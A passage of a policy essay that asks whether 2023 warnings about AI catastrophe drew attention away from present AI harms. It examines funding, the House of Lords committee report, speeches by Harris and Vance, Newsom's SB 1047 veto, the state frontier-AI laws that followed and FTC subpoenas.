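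These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but a slower change might not show yet because foundations plan their grants months ahead. Grants for AI safety have also grown so quickly that work on present harms may be receiving a smaller share of AI funding even if no group has lost a grant. The money for AI safety need not have come from that work. The largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds biosecurity, and any money it moved to AI could have come from there.

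Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that talk of climate catastrophe distracts from overfishing or habitat loss, though he didn't think this settled anything. He argued that hardly any environmentalists care only about the near term, and that those who do have complained that climate change takes all the attention. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and that share has fallen over three decades while concern about the climate grew. The share might have fallen faster if governments had worried less about carbon dioxide.

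Together, the five strands make it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 did serious, immediate damage to work on AI's present harms, but the strands hardly bear on dangers outside AI. Grunewald noticed that Richards and colleagues were worried about those dangers too, but he didn't measure what happened to any of the dangers.

He also came to think that the dispute was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about distraction. This goes too far, because two ministers could agree fully about the size of the risks and still disagree about whether an AI summit had taken up the time their officials needed for a law on software used in hiring.

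### What happened in the press

Grunewald did not count news stories. A direct test would sort front-page articles about AI by subject each week and check whether stories about fraud or bias became rarer as stories about extinction became more common. Zhu's model could then separate competition between the two kinds of story from a general rise in AI coverage. The count would also have to include articles on subjects other than AI, because an article about superintelligence may replace one about floods rather than one about deepfakes.

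The reaction to Coxon's resignation shows why counting headlines about extinction would not be enough. Within a week, both Ball and Lennard had used the warning as an occasion to write about present harms. Two columns can't show how coverage changed overall, and an editor may have dropped another story to make room for them. But they resemble the reinforcement that researchers found in news about diseases more than the competition between the deficit and the war.

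### The Lords committee

The House of Lords committee that described Britain's shift toward AI safety also wanted to reverse part of it. In its February 2024 report, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It thought an existential catastrophe was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten.

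This is the other-dangers argument in an official document, with a ranking, an allocation and a warning about distraction. The evidence for the warning, that existential risk distracts from more immediate risks, was thin. The committee's footnote cites one witness and a written submission from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and stands to lose from strict safety rules. In the same report, the committee warned at length about vested interests capturing regulation.

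Economic competition explains at least as much of the committee's position. The committee feared that Britain would fall behind other countries and come to depend on foreign technology companies, and it asked for more computing power, more skilled workers and more support for university start-ups. It also wanted faster action on cybercrime, child sexual abuse material, disinformation and discrimination.

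The committee still wanted the government to address catastrophic risk. It defined a catastrophe as an event with more than 1,000 deaths in Britain or more than £10 billion in damage, said there were no agreed warning signs for one, and called for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models. This caution is somewhat at odds with its confidence about the next ten years. Stuart Russell had told the committee that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but that he could not be certain this would take more than 20 years to fix. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack that lasted several days. The forecast may still be right, since a hack is very far from extinction, but one of the reasons for it is now weaker.

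There is little evidence that the report led to any reduction in safety work. *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024) shows that the House of Lords did not debate it until November 21, 2024. By then almost ten months had passed, and the country had held a general election. The government later renamed the Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute still tests the most advanced models.

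### From London to Paris

On November 1, 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about harms that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

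In her speech, Harris used "existential" to describe a disaster in one person's life, which is not Bostrom's sense of the word. She did not say that extinction deserved less attention, and she asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. If she had been arguing about which danger was larger, using the word in this different sense would have been a confusion.

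Rivalry between allies may explain the timing of Harris's speech. Biden had signed his executive order two days earlier, and the speech mentioned the British summit only briefly, according to a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2023). A British official told Reuters that it was "not necessarily a bad thing" for the Americans to announce a "policy blitz" that week. Whatever the motive, the speech is evidence that a government can use the case for addressing present harms to add to its agenda.

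Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit of February 2025, Harris's successor, Vice President JD Vance, said he had not come to discuss AI safety, the title of the earlier conference, and added, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His stated reason was that too much regulation could cripple a growing industry (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*).

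Vance put economic opportunity ahead of safety, whereas critics of AI doom argue that dangers such as fraud or climate change matter more. Those critics might welcome a politician who stops talking about catastrophe, but a government that avoids regulation for the sake of growth will also be slow to regulate biased algorithms. Business interests and the race with China explain his position better than anything the critics had written. Michael Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" and said they matched the lobby group's own goals.

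### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, had the clearest effect of these decisions because it stopped a bill that the legislature had already passed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. It would also have required them to have a way to switch their models off.

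In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) explained that he was vetoing the bill partly because it covered only the largest models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", and because it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, some of those concerned deepfakes, including two that protect performers from AI copies of themselves.

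The phrase "specific, known risks" sounds like the argument for putting present harms first, but the rest of the letter does not fit that argument well. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His complaint that the bill left out smaller models is, on its own, a reason to extend the bill to them rather than to have no law.

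State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that the dangers were speculative. He told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. If he was right, the bill dealt with a present danger too, and the choice between present and future harms was partly a matter of labeling.

Industry pressure is another possible explanation for the veto. Silicon Valley had opposed the bill, and Newsom opens his letter by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that strict rules could burden those companies as they compete globally. Nobody outside his office can say how much each reason counted. But he could have signed both SB 1047 and the deepfake bills in the same month, so signing laws on known risks did not require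 him to veto SB 1047.

### The laws that followed

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes it along with the laws that followed in other states:

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
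| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits.

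SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and does not make them build in an off switch. But like SB 1047, it applies only to developers of the largest models, the feature that Newsom had said would give the public false security. The lighter burden on companies therefore explains his change of position better than the objection in his veto letter does. The veto delayed a law on catastrophic risk by about a year and probably made it weaker. The argument about known harms may have made the veto easier to defend, but there is little sign that it caused the veto.

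The number of laws on present harms kept growing over the same period. After California's bills of 2024, Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Colorado's legislature voted in 2025 to postpone its law against discrimination by algorithms, but the pressure came from businesses worried about the cost of complying, not from people worried about extinction. A count of new laws doesn't show how well they are enforced, or how many more would have passed without the debate about catastrophe.

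One US agency now deals with both kinds of danger. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which was meant to protect customers from dishonest companies, to examine how companies handle dangerous models. Unless Congress funds more investigators, the hours spent on these inquiries will not be available for investigating AI-enabled scams.
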